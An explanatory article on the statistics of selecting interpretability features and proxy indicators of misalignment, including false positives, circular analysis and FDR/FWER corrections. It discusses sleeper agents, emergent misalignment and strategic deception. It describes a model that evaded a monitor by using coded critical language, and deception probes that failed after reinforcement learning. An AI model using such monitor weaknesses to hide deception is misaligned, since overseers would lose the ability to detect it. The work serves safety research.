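# Selecting interpretability features and proxy indicators of misalignment when thousands of candidates are tested

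## What is being selected, and from how many candidates

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Safety researchers hope it will give them early warnings. If a language model has learned in training to deceive or harm people, that tendency might leave a trace in the model's internal numbers before it shows in the model's answers. Researchers have to look for this trace among thousands or millions of candidates, because current tools split a model's internal state into that many separate signals. Nearly all of the signals have nothing to do with harm, but some will look related to it by chance.

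### Activations, latents and three ways to test them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in "activation space", which has one dimension for each number in the list. A direction in this space is a pattern of numbers that rise and fall together.

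Reading the numbers one at a time does not get far, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: the network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, stress that superposition remains a hypothesis where large language models are concerned. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds on it all the same. An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the activations *h* at one place in the model as a sparse combination of many learned directions:

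z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,  minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder turns *h* into a much longer list *z*, with ReLU setting every negative entry to zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. The penalty uses size because a count of the non-zero entries, though more natural, provides no useful gradient for training. But penalising size also shrinks entries that ought to be large, so many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries for each token.

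Each entry of *z* is a latent. It has an activation value that changes from token to token and a fixed direction, which is its column in the decoder matrix. Researchers usually name a latent after the texts on which its value is highest, and often have another language model write the label. Whether such labels are accurate is a separate question. The example from here on is a hypothetical latent labelled "deception" because its strongest activations fall on passages about lies and betrayal. A latent, or any other direction, becomes a "feature" once somebody claims that it represents something nameable, although many authors use "latent" and "feature" interchangeably.

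Some candidates come from labelled examples instead. A linear probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property from activations. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The probe was just the average activation on exchanges in which the assistant answers "yes" to the question whether it is doing something dangerous, minus the average on exchanges in which it answers "no". It picked out the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.)

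Probes only read activations, so researchers intervene on a direction to find out whether it affects the model's output. In steering, they add a multiple α of a direction *d* to the activations, h′ = h + αd, and observe the output. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered Google's open model Gemma 3 27B along a latent associated with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The share of answers that a grading model scored as misaligned rose from near zero to 62%. In ablation, researchers subtract a latent's contribution or replace its value with a reference value such as its average. If a model stops giving false answers when the "deception" latent is ablated, the latent contributed to them.

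### Misalignment and the signals that stand in for it

A misaligned model's behaviour serves ends that its developers did not intend. This definition is too vague to measure, so experimenters narrow it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Merely expressing a wish for more power does not count. They put 44 prompts to each model and have OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the replies against a rubric.

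This works when a model replies to a request for quick money by recommending a bank robbery. It works much less well for the case that most worries safety researchers, a model that hides what it is doing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. A model that can do this and can recognise a test could behave well for as long as the test lasts. Even a full transcript doesn't settle whether a model is being deceptive, because that depends on what the model believes and aims at. The paper discusses a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This could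 be a plan to fool the monitor or just a trained reflex, and its descriptions look the same either way. Similarly, a model that lies after a prompt has cast it as a liar may only be following instructions.

Researchers therefore use proxy indicators, measurable signals that they treat as evidence of misalignment they cannot observe directly. An internal proxy would be the average activation of the "deception" latent. A behavioural proxy is how often a model's written reasoning mentions a persona other than its own. Wang and colleagues found such mentions, including of a "bad boy" persona, in versions of OpenAI's o3-mini that they had rewarded for wrong answers.

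A proxy should be checked against models whose condition is already known. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as sleeper agents. The most convenient source of them at present is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues got the same effect from bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Vetter and colleagues reproduced it in four open models, with 17% to 35% of answers misaligned, compared with less than 1% after fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note that the harm, though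 broad, is uneven across evaluation questions.

Smith and colleagues ask whether a sleeper agent, a type of model organism, deceives strategically or only executes a conditioned response to its trigger. If the response is only conditioned, a detector that works on the sleeper agent may not work on a model that deceives strategically.

### The size of the pool

Even small models have large pools of candidate features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses an SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. The open SAEs that Vetter and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B have about 131,000 latents each, and the one for Gemma 3 27B has 262,000. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o has about 2.1 million, of which 64 are active on any one token.

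Each of these figures is for a single layer. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so an SAE of the same width at every layer would give about 5.5 million latents. Probes add more candidates, since a researcher can train a new one for every layer and every choice of training examples.

Most latents can be set aside quickly, but this can leave thousands of candidates. Vetter and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on harmful and on harmless data, and found that between 7% and 27% of latents changed their average activation at all. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, that is roughly 9,000 to 35,000. Of the 200 that rose most and the 200 that fell most, the majority had no visible link to alignment and tracked things like prompt structure or particular tokens. Wang and colleagues narrowed 2.1 million latents to ten by ranking and then steering.

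### Errors, p-values and power

Suppose a researcher compares the average activation of the "deception" latent in transcripts where a model deceives a user and transcripts where it does not. The null hypothesis is that the latent's activation is unrelated to deception, so any gap between the averages comes from chance in which transcripts were available. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which also depends on how plausible a link between the latent and deception was beforehand. For a latent drawn from a pool of two million, such a link is not very plausible.

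Accepting a latent that has no relation to deception is a false positive, and rejecting one that does is a false negative. Power is the probability that the test accepts a latent whose relation to deception is real. It grows with the size of the effect and the number of transcripts, and shrinks as the researcher makes the threshold stricter. If deception raises the latent's activation by half a standard deviation, a two-sided test with 20 transcripts of each kind finds the difference about 35% of the time at the customary threshold of p < 0.05, and about 4% of the time at p < 0.001. With 100 of each kind, it finds the difference about 94% of the time at p < 0.05 and 60% at p < 0.001. A stricter threshold therefore requires more data, and data on misaligned models is scarce.

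The same trade-off applies to a finished detector, but its errors concern single conversations or actions rather than candidates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using AI agents, a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. At a stricter threshold, with false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9%.

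### Four claims about one latent

Calling something a "deception latent" can mean that it correlates with deceptive behaviour, that it represents the concept of deception, that it causes deceptive behaviour, or that its activation is a warning sign of misalignment in a model nobody has examined yet. Researchers easily switch between these claims, but evidence for one often doesn't support another.

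For the correlation claim, the latent has to be more active when a model deceives than when it does not. This difference has to appear in transcripts that weren't used to choose the latent, and be large enough to allow for all the other latents the researcher looked at. A suitable label doesn't guarantee such a correlation. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game in which the holder of a secret role gains by denying it, and every model lied at least once. In a Gemma SAE, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive through most of the lies. The work is preliminary, with between 2 and 30 games per model, but it casts doubt on picking latents by searching their labels.

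The concept claim needs more evidence, because a latent can track something that often accompanies deception rather than deception itself. In a second experiment, on insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated runs in which the model made the illicit trade from runs in which it refused. The top latents included ones for securities regulation and trade-execution code. They interpret this as a sign that SAEs capture ethically relevant structure, but another possible explanation is that some transcripts contain more trading text than others. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) lists among its hypotheses that probes detect a correlate of deception, such as computational entropy. To support the concept claim, a researcher would need honest and deceptive transcripts matched for topic and wording, along with examples of honest mistakes and stories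 about liars. If the "deception" latent activates on the stories but not when the model itself lies, it represents deception as a topic and would not help a monitor detect the model's own lies.

Only intervention can establish that a model uses the information a probe finds in it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that a probe's success does not show this, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how much what a probe detects can differ from what the model uses, taking a truthfulness probe in Gemma 2 9B. They ranked SAE latents by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers,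 compared with about 6% for equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random sets.

Those latents control what the model answers, but even the 27% doesn't show that removing them makes it honest. In a breakdown of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True, and accuracy did not improve when the model was instructed to deceive.

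A test of causation can also be too easy to pass. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) steered features while a model either revealed or withheld a secret key, and collected 112 "deception features" that flipped the answer. A feature would also qualify if steering it merely disrupted the model enough to change its answer, so the causal claim for the "deception" latent also needs a comparison with random latents steered equally strongly.

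Safety work most needs the warning claim, which is also the hardest to support. Testing it requires models that played no part in the selection, a threshold fixed in advance, and enough harmless models to estimate the false alarm rate. Wang and colleagues come closest with a latent they named "toxic persona". Its rise after fine-tuning perfectly separated misaligned from aligned versions of GPT-4o in their main comparison. The rise was already visible when 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which their behavioural test still detected no misalignment. But these were brief fine-tunes of one model, and the latent was found by searching models of the same kind. Such signals can fail badly in other settings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376, worse than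 guessing, after reinforcement learning that had never targeted the probes.

A signal can give good warning of misalignment without causing it. The sleeper-agent probe was a useful detector even though there was no evidence that the model relied on the direction the probe measured. Latents that can cause misalignment may still be poor warning signals. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, Vetter and colleagues found that the latents best at inducing misalignment in a healthy model did not consistently remove it when steered the other way in models that fine-tuning had made misaligned. A monitor built on those latents could miss misalignment that arises through a different mechanism in another model.

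## How searching many candidates produces false positives

If the "deception" latent has nothing to do with deception, a researcher who tests only that latent at p < 0.05 has a 5% chance of accepting it. But researchers rarely test just one latent. The SAE that Enkhbayar used for Pythia-70M has 32,768. If none of them were related to deception and a researcher tested them all at this threshold, about 1,638 (0.05 × 32,768) would pass. About 33 would pass even at p < 0.001, and about three at p < 0.0001.

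In a list of 1,638 latents, a few will probably have labels about lies, crime or manipulation. A researcher reading the list will notice these first, and the labels will make a chance result look like a discovery.

### The share of findings that are false

Some latents probably are related to deception. Suppose 1% of the 32,768 are, which is about 328, and the test has a power of 0.8. About 262 of those will pass, along with 5% of the other 32,440, which is 1,622. Of the 1,884 latents that pass, 86% are false positives, although each has a p-value below 0.05.

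In general, if π is the share of candidates that are real and α is the threshold, then

share of findings that are false = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π]

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives an equivalent formula using the odds R = π/(1 − π). A finding is more likely true than false only if power × R is greater than α. With a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05, R has to exceed 1/16, so nearly 6% of the latents, or more than 1,900, would have to be real. The paper's example is a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that just passes p < 0.05 is twelve times as likely to be real as it was before the study, but the probability is still only 0.12%.

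Collecting more data without changing the threshold helps surprisingly little. The table covers a pool of latents in which 1% are real candidates, each half a standard deviation more active in deceptive transcripts. It uses the power figures given earlier for 20 and 100 transcripts of each kind.

| Transcripts of each kind | Threshold | Real latents accepted | False latents accepted | Share false |
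|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | p < 0.05 | 115 | 1,622 | 93% |
| 100 | p < 0.05 | 308 | 1,622 | 84% |
| 20 | p < 0.001 | 13 | 32 | 71% |
| 100 | p < 0.001 | 197 | 32 | 14% |

With five times as much data, the search finds most of the real latents, but the number of false ones stays the same because it depends only on the threshold. A stricter threshold removes nearly all the false latents, but with only 20 transcripts it also removes nearly all the real ones.

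The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows how many latents are related to deception. With a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 0.05, false positives would make up 36% of the latents that pass the test if 10% of all latents were related to deception, and 98% if 0.1% were.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect but object that Ioannidis's model makes even strong studies look like weak evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answers that his equations work for any p-value, not just those near 0.05. The 86% is therefore an average over all the latents that pass. A latent with a p-value of 0.04 is more than 86% likely to be false, while one with a p-value of 10⁻¹² is much less likely to be a chance result.

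The framework also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, a problem that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out. Many latents will have a tiny correlation with deception, so the researcher has to decide how large a correlation must be to count as real.

### Why the top candidate looks better than it is

Researchers usually rank latents and look at the top of the list, where chance has the most influence. The standard error of a correlation measures how much it varies between samples. When the true correlation is zero, it is about 1/√n, or 0.045 with 500 prompts, so a single unrelated latent will rarely show a correlation beyond ±0.09. But among 32,768 independent latents that are pure noise, the largest correlation will on average be about 0.18, or 4.1 standard errors above zero. If strong negative correlations count as well, the average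 rises to about 0.19, or 4.3 standard errors from zero. A latent that far from zero would have a p-value of about 0.00002 if tested by itself.

This accidental maximum depends much more on the number of prompts than on the number of latents. With 32,768 latents, reducing the prompts from 500 to 50 raises it from 0.19 to about 0.55. Keeping 500 prompts but increasing the latents to 2.1 million, the number in OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o, raises it only to about 0.23.

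The same distortion, which statisticians call the winner's curse, also affects real latents. A latent with a true correlation of 0.10 needs a measured correlation of about 0.19 to reach the top of this list, which happens only about 2% of the time, when noise adds the other 0.09. If it comes first, its measured effect is nearly double its true one. A researcher who uses that figure to plan a follow-up experiment will collect too few prompts, and may then wrongly conclude that the latent was a false positive.

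### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Because of the winner's curse, a researcher who selects a candidate for its high score and then reports that score as an estimate of its effect tends to overstate the effect. This error is called circular analysis, or "double dipping". The best-known case comes from brain imaging, where a scanner measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels.

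In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that some correlations between brain activity and personality were too high to be credible. Measurement error limits the correlation between two measures to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for brain scans, the limit is 0.74, but one study had reported 0.96. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

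Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. They averaged the voxels that correlated positively with a personality score at p < 0.01, and the average correlated very highly with the score, which was also random. With ten subjects, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass that threshold. Averaging raises the correlation further because the voxels' random differences cancel out, leaving the accidental agreement for which they were selected. Similarly, a "misalignment score" that averaged the 100 best latents could look much more accurate than any single latent if the researcher evaluated it on the transcripts used to choose them, even if it were useless on new transcripts.

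Circular analysis can also create false differences between groups. Vul and colleagues discuss a study of jealousy in which activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen the location for its correlation in men, so the selection inflated only the men's figure. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake by choosing the latent that best separates honest from deceptive answers in a misaligned model, then showing that it separates them poorly in an aligned one.

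Grouping candidates by their starting values can also produce false positives. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who split neurons by their activity before a treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet only by chance, so their activity would have risen without the treatment. For the same reason, latents that look inactive before fine-tuning can seem to become active afterwards.

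The remedy is to select latents on one part of the data and measure them on another. If a researcher picks a pure-noise latent using 250 prompts, its expected correlation on 250 new ones is zero, with a standard error of 0.063. But no step of the selection can use the data held out for measurement. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues trained a classifier on half of their brain scans to recognise which task a person was doing, and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was above 90%, both on the scans and on random numbers, because they had deliberately used all the data to choose the classifier's voxels. When they chose the voxels independently of the test data, accuracy on the task fell to chance. The classifier could still recognise the type of object the person was looking at, with about 75% accuracy, so the circular analysis had made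 an absent signal look as strong as a real one. A probe trained on SAE latents has the same weakness if the researcher shortlists the latents before splitting the transcripts.

Correcting for the number of tests does not fix this. The same group simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B. They located the region by comparing A with another condition, D, using a properly corrected threshold. When they compared A with B in the voxels they had found, the difference was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 runs instead of the expected five. The region was real, but they had tended to select voxels where noise raised the response to A.

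Researchers disagree about how much this harmed brain research. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, call the argument overstated and say it restates points the field already knew. Nichols, Vul and three others later compared their views in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that slight distortions are common, severe errors are less common, and circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size. Nichols thought that circularity produces few false positives, and noted that the bias shrinks to nothing as the true effect grows. Larger samples have since given much lower correlations. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* cites a study of 884 people in which the highest correlation between resting brain activity and personality was 0.27. This suggests that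 values around 0.9 were never realistic, although the study did not directly replicate the earlier experiments.

### Tests that nobody counts

Researchers have often run more tests than there are latents in the SAE. A latent has a value for every token, so the researcher must reduce these to one number per transcript, such as the last token's value, the average or the maximum. The researcher also chooses among several layers, prompt wordings and definitions of deception. With six layers, three pooling methods, three prompt templates and two definitions, there are 108 versions of the analysis. Each layer has its own SAE, so at 32,768 latents per layer this comes to 3.5 million comparisons, even if the researcher reports only the best version. If the comparisons were all independent, the largest accidental correlation on 500 prompts would rise from 0.19 to about 0.23.

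A small search can also produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper named after a brain-scanning experiment on a dead fish, demonstrates this with BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 film-review sentences through it. They then tested each combination of layer and principal component (a direction along which the activations vary a lot) for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several combinations passed p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple testing, and they do not expect these correlations to survive such a correction. If a paper reported only the best combination, readers would not know that the others had been tested.

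Researchers often make these choices in good faith. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) discusses brain-recording studies in which researchers choose the time window to analyse after looking at the data, because response timing varies between experiments and a fixed window might miss the response. Choosing a token position after plotting a latent's activations has the same justification, but every position the researcher could have chosen adds a comparison. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they no longer know which came first, and by then nobody can say how many tests they ran.

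Tests run by other research groups also make a false positive more likely. If ten groups independently test the same latent at p < 0.05, and it is unrelated to misalignment, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a positive result, and that group is the most likely to publish.

One way to keep count of the candidates tested is to test all of them openly. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses SAEs to find differences between groups of texts, such as survey answers from people who did and did not receive some information. The method tests all of the roughly 10,000 concepts in an SAE, even with only a few hundred texts, instead of letting a researcher pick promising ones after reading the answers. Carlson also argues that trying several SAEs to get a desired result is unlikely to work, because different SAEs tend to learn similar features. This argument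 is fair for the choice of SAE, but it doesn't cover the choice of labels or prompts.

### When latents are not independent

The figures for the largest accidental correlation rely on the latents being independent, but many latents respond to overlapping text. The expected number of false positives is still 1,638, because it is the sum of each unrelated latent's 5% chance of passing, whether or not the latents are independent.

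Dependence between latents changes how far the actual number of false positives can be from 1,638. If the latents are independent, the standard deviation is about 39, so nearly all searches would produce between 1,560 and 1,720 false positives. If the latents instead came in groups of 100 exact copies, each group would pass or fail together, the standard deviation would be about 395, and nearly all searches would produce between 850 and 2,430. Real latents fall somewhere between these cases. A researcher who finds 2,300 significant latents when 1,638 are expected by chance therefore can't conclude that the extra ones are real without knowing how strongly the latents depend on each other.

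Dependence between candidates also lowers the largest score expected by chance, though not by much. If the candidates came in groups of 100 copies, only 328 would be distinct, and the largest score from noise would still be about 3.1 standard errors from zero, which is a correlation of 0.14 on 500 prompts.

False positives also tend to occur in groups of related candidates. If latents for "lying", "betrayal" and "manipulation" all pass but activate on the same passages, they may be one chance result counted three times. Brain researchers ran into this problem because scans are usually smoothed, which makes neighbouring voxels similar. Some assumed that a cluster of ten significant voxels was too large to occur by chance. When Vul and colleagues simulated one study's settings on pure noise, nearly every run produced such a cluster. The minimum size should have been 41 voxels.

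### Large effects and cheap data

One reasonable objection is that false positives are less of a problem for language models than for brain scans. Brain scans are expensive, but a language model can answer 10,000 prompts in an afternoon. With that many prompts, the largest accidental correlation among 32,768 latents is only about 0.04. Effects in neural networks can also be very large. Steering one latent raised the share of misaligned answers in Gemma 3 27B from near zero to 62%, which chance in the choice of prompts cannot plausibly explain.

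The objection is correct for large effects measured on many prompts. But about 5% of unrelated latents pass p < 0.05 regardless of the number of prompts, so the researcher has to check the effect size as well as the p-value. With a million prompts, even a correlation of 0.002 would be significant.

Collecting more prompts does not remove systematic artefacts either. If the trade-execution latent in DeLeeuw and colleagues' insider-trading experiment ranked high only because some transcripts contained more trading text, then collecting more transcripts in the same way would make it look more convincing. Ioannidis models such problems with *u*, the share of would-be negative analyses that become positive findings because of bias in the design, data, analysis or reporting. If *u* is 0.1, the false share in the example with 1% real latents rises from 86% to 95%. Even with unlimited data and no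 chance errors, the share of findings that are true cannot exceed R/(R + u), where R is the ratio of real latents to the rest. In this example that limit is about 9%, which is only an illustration because nobody has measured *u* for SAE latents.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction. Standard statistics deals with estimation error, such as variation between datasets and missing corrections. It does not help when an explanation fits the network badly, several incompatible explanations fit equally well, or the researcher has measured something other than what the claim is about. Some effects are also large compared with chance but not compared with those in a randomised network.

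Finally, prompts are not models. Suppose a latent's average activation varies between fine-tuned models with standard deviation σ_m, for reasons such as the random seed, and varies between prompts within a model with standard deviation σ_p. If a researcher tests M models on P separate prompts each, the variance of the overall average is

σ_m²/M + σ_p²/(M × P)

More prompts shrink only the second term. If σ_m is a fifth of σ_p, then with four models, going from 100 to 10,000 prompts per model reduces the standard error by about 10%. Going from four models to eight, with 100 prompts each, reduces it by 29%. The consensus paper by Kriegeskorte and colleagues has the same rule for brain scans, where a claim about people in general requires scanning new people rather than rescanning the same ones. Misaligned models are much harder to obtain than prompts. With one misaligned model and one healthy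 one, no number of prompts can distinguish the effect of misalignment from any other difference between the two training runs.

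## Corrections based on p-values

A correction for multiple testing is a rule for how far to lower the p-value threshold when a researcher tests many candidates. The rule depends on which kind of error the researcher wants to limit.

### Two error rates

Suppose a search accepts R latents, of which V have nothing to do with deception. The researcher knows R but not V. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least one:

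FWER = P(V > 0)

The false discovery rate (FDR) concerns the share V/R instead. It is the average of this share over imagined repetitions of the whole study:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The denominator max(R, 1) makes the share zero when the search accepts nothing. Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, writes this convention as 0/0 = 0.

The FWER is the probability that the list contains at least one false positive, and the FDR is the expected proportion of the list that is false. A search that always accepts 100 latents, five of them false, has an FDR of 5% and an FWER of 100%. Its results would be a good shortlist for further experiments, but they wouldn't support the claim that every latent on the list tracks deception.

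If none of the latents is related to deception, anything the search accepts is false, so the two rates are equal. A 5% error rate is then little reassurance to somebody who already has a result. Hemerik (2026) points out in *Multiple Testing* that when every null hypothesis is true, a procedure with an FWER of 5% will still occasionally accept something, and the list is then certain to contain a false positive.

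### Four procedures

The four standard procedures all start from *m* p-values, sorted from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, p₍ₘ₎, and an error level α.

**Bonferroni** accepts every candidate with p ≤ α/m, so each unrelated candidate has at most an α/m chance of passing. The probability that at least one of them passes is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities, so the FWER is at most m × α/m = α, whether or not the candidates are independent. But Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when latents overlap heavily, since it counts 100 near-copies as 100 separate tests.

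**Holm** compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and accepts every candidate before that one. To see why the looser thresholds are safe, suppose N of the candidates are unrelated. With probability at least 1 − α, all N of their p-values are above α/N. If Holm reaches one of them, it has so far accepted only real candidates, so at least N candidates remain and the threshold is at most α/N. The unrelated candidate therefore fails, and the procedure stops. This means Holm controls the FWER under any dependence, and it accepts everything Bonferroni accepts and sometimes more.

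**Benjamini-Hochberg** (BH) controls the FDR. It finds the largest rank *i* for which p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ iα/m and accepts the *i* candidates with the smallest p-values. A threshold *t* lets through at most about m × t unrelated candidates, so if *i* candidates pass in total, the false share is at most about mt/i. That share stays at or below α as long as t ≤ iα/m.

BH is valid if the p-values are independent or have a form of positive dependence called PRDS. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) explains PRDS as the condition that a small p-value for one unrelated candidate does not make small p-values for the others less likely.

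**Benjamini-Yekutieli** (BY) is BH with α divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. It controls the FDR under any dependence.

The table applies these rules to ten p-values at α = 0.05. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005 throughout.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | BH threshold | BY threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
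| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Without a correction, seven candidates pass. Bonferroni accepts only the first, because the second p-value, 0.0052, is above the threshold of 0.005. Holm accepts two, because its threshold rises to 0.0056 for the second candidate, but the third p-value, 0.009, is above 0.0063. BH accepts six, because the sixth p-value, 0.028, is below 0.030, while the seventh, 0.045, is above 0.035. BY divides every BH threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, and accepts only the first candidate.

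With 32,768 latents the sum is about 11, so BY at 5% amounts to BH at 0.46%. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes such worst-case protection as substantially conservative and less powerful. The same sum also gives a bound for BH. If a researcher assumes nothing about dependence, BH at 5% guarantees only that the FDR is below about 55%.

It is unclear whether SAE latents satisfy PRDS. Latents that respond to overlapping text will often rise together, which is harmless. But in an SAE that keeps only the *k* largest entries for each token, a rise in one latent can push another to zero. Carlson argues that the dependence is too complicated to assume PRDS. BH may still be usable, because the 55% is a worst case and *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves an FDR bound for some negatively dependent p-values without BY's logarithmic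 penalty. A paper that relies on BH should at least report how many latents survive BY.

### Choosing favourites from the list

An FDR guarantee covers the whole list of accepted candidates. Interpretability researchers rarely report the whole list, and Enkhbayar notes that they often pick features that "look interpretable".

Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 latents between deceptive and honest transcripts. The deceptive transcripts all start with an instruction that the honest ones lack, and 900 latents respond to it strongly enough to be certain to pass. The other 100 are unrelated to the difference, but all have labels about lies or crime. With at least 900 latents accepted, the BH threshold is at least 900 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.045, so four or five of the 100 will pass by chance. The FDR is only about 0.5%. But if the researcher then drops the 900 as uninteresting and reports the four or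 five with labels about lies or crime, every reported latent is a false positive.

This case is extreme, but the habit behind it is normal. For example, anybody looking for misalignment would discard the prompt-structure latents that Vetter and colleagues found. Reporting only the "top ten" is also a problem. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) warns that a BH list loses its guarantee if the researcher keeps only the smallest p-values and decides how many to keep after seeing the results.

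An FWER guarantee still holds after this kind of selection. If the full list has a 95% chance of containing no false positives, any part of it has at least that chance.

*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) argues that FDR control also holds if the researcher selects some of the discoveries independently of their p-values. But its proof treats the false positives as randomly scattered through the list. In the example, the researcher picked by label without looking at any p-values, but the labels separated the real differences from the chance ones, and every pick was a false positive.

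The simplest remedy is to choose the interesting latents before looking at the results and correct within that group. If the 100 tests are independent, BH applied only to them would accept none of them 95% of the time. For researchers who want to choose afterwards, *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2012) proposes upper bounds on the number of false candidates in a set. The bounds hold for every subset simultaneously, so the researcher can pick any set for any reason.

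### Where valid p-values come from

Corrections based on p-values are only reliable if the p-values are valid. A p-value is valid if, for every *c*, an unrelated candidate has a probability of at most *c* of getting a p-value of *c* or less. With thousands of latents, this has to hold for very small values of *c*, where the normal approximation used in many textbook tests is least reliable. SAE latents are zero on most tokens and occasionally large, so they are far from normally distributed.

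A permutation test avoids the approximation. The researcher measures the difference in a latent's activation between deceptive and honest transcripts, shuffles the labels among the transcripts, and measures the difference again. The p-value is the share of all arrangements, including the original one, that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The test works if the transcripts are interchangeable when the latent is unrelated to deception. Hemerik illustrates the method with the weight and fuel economy of five cars, which correlate at −0.64. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 29 give a correlation at least that strong, so p = 0.24.

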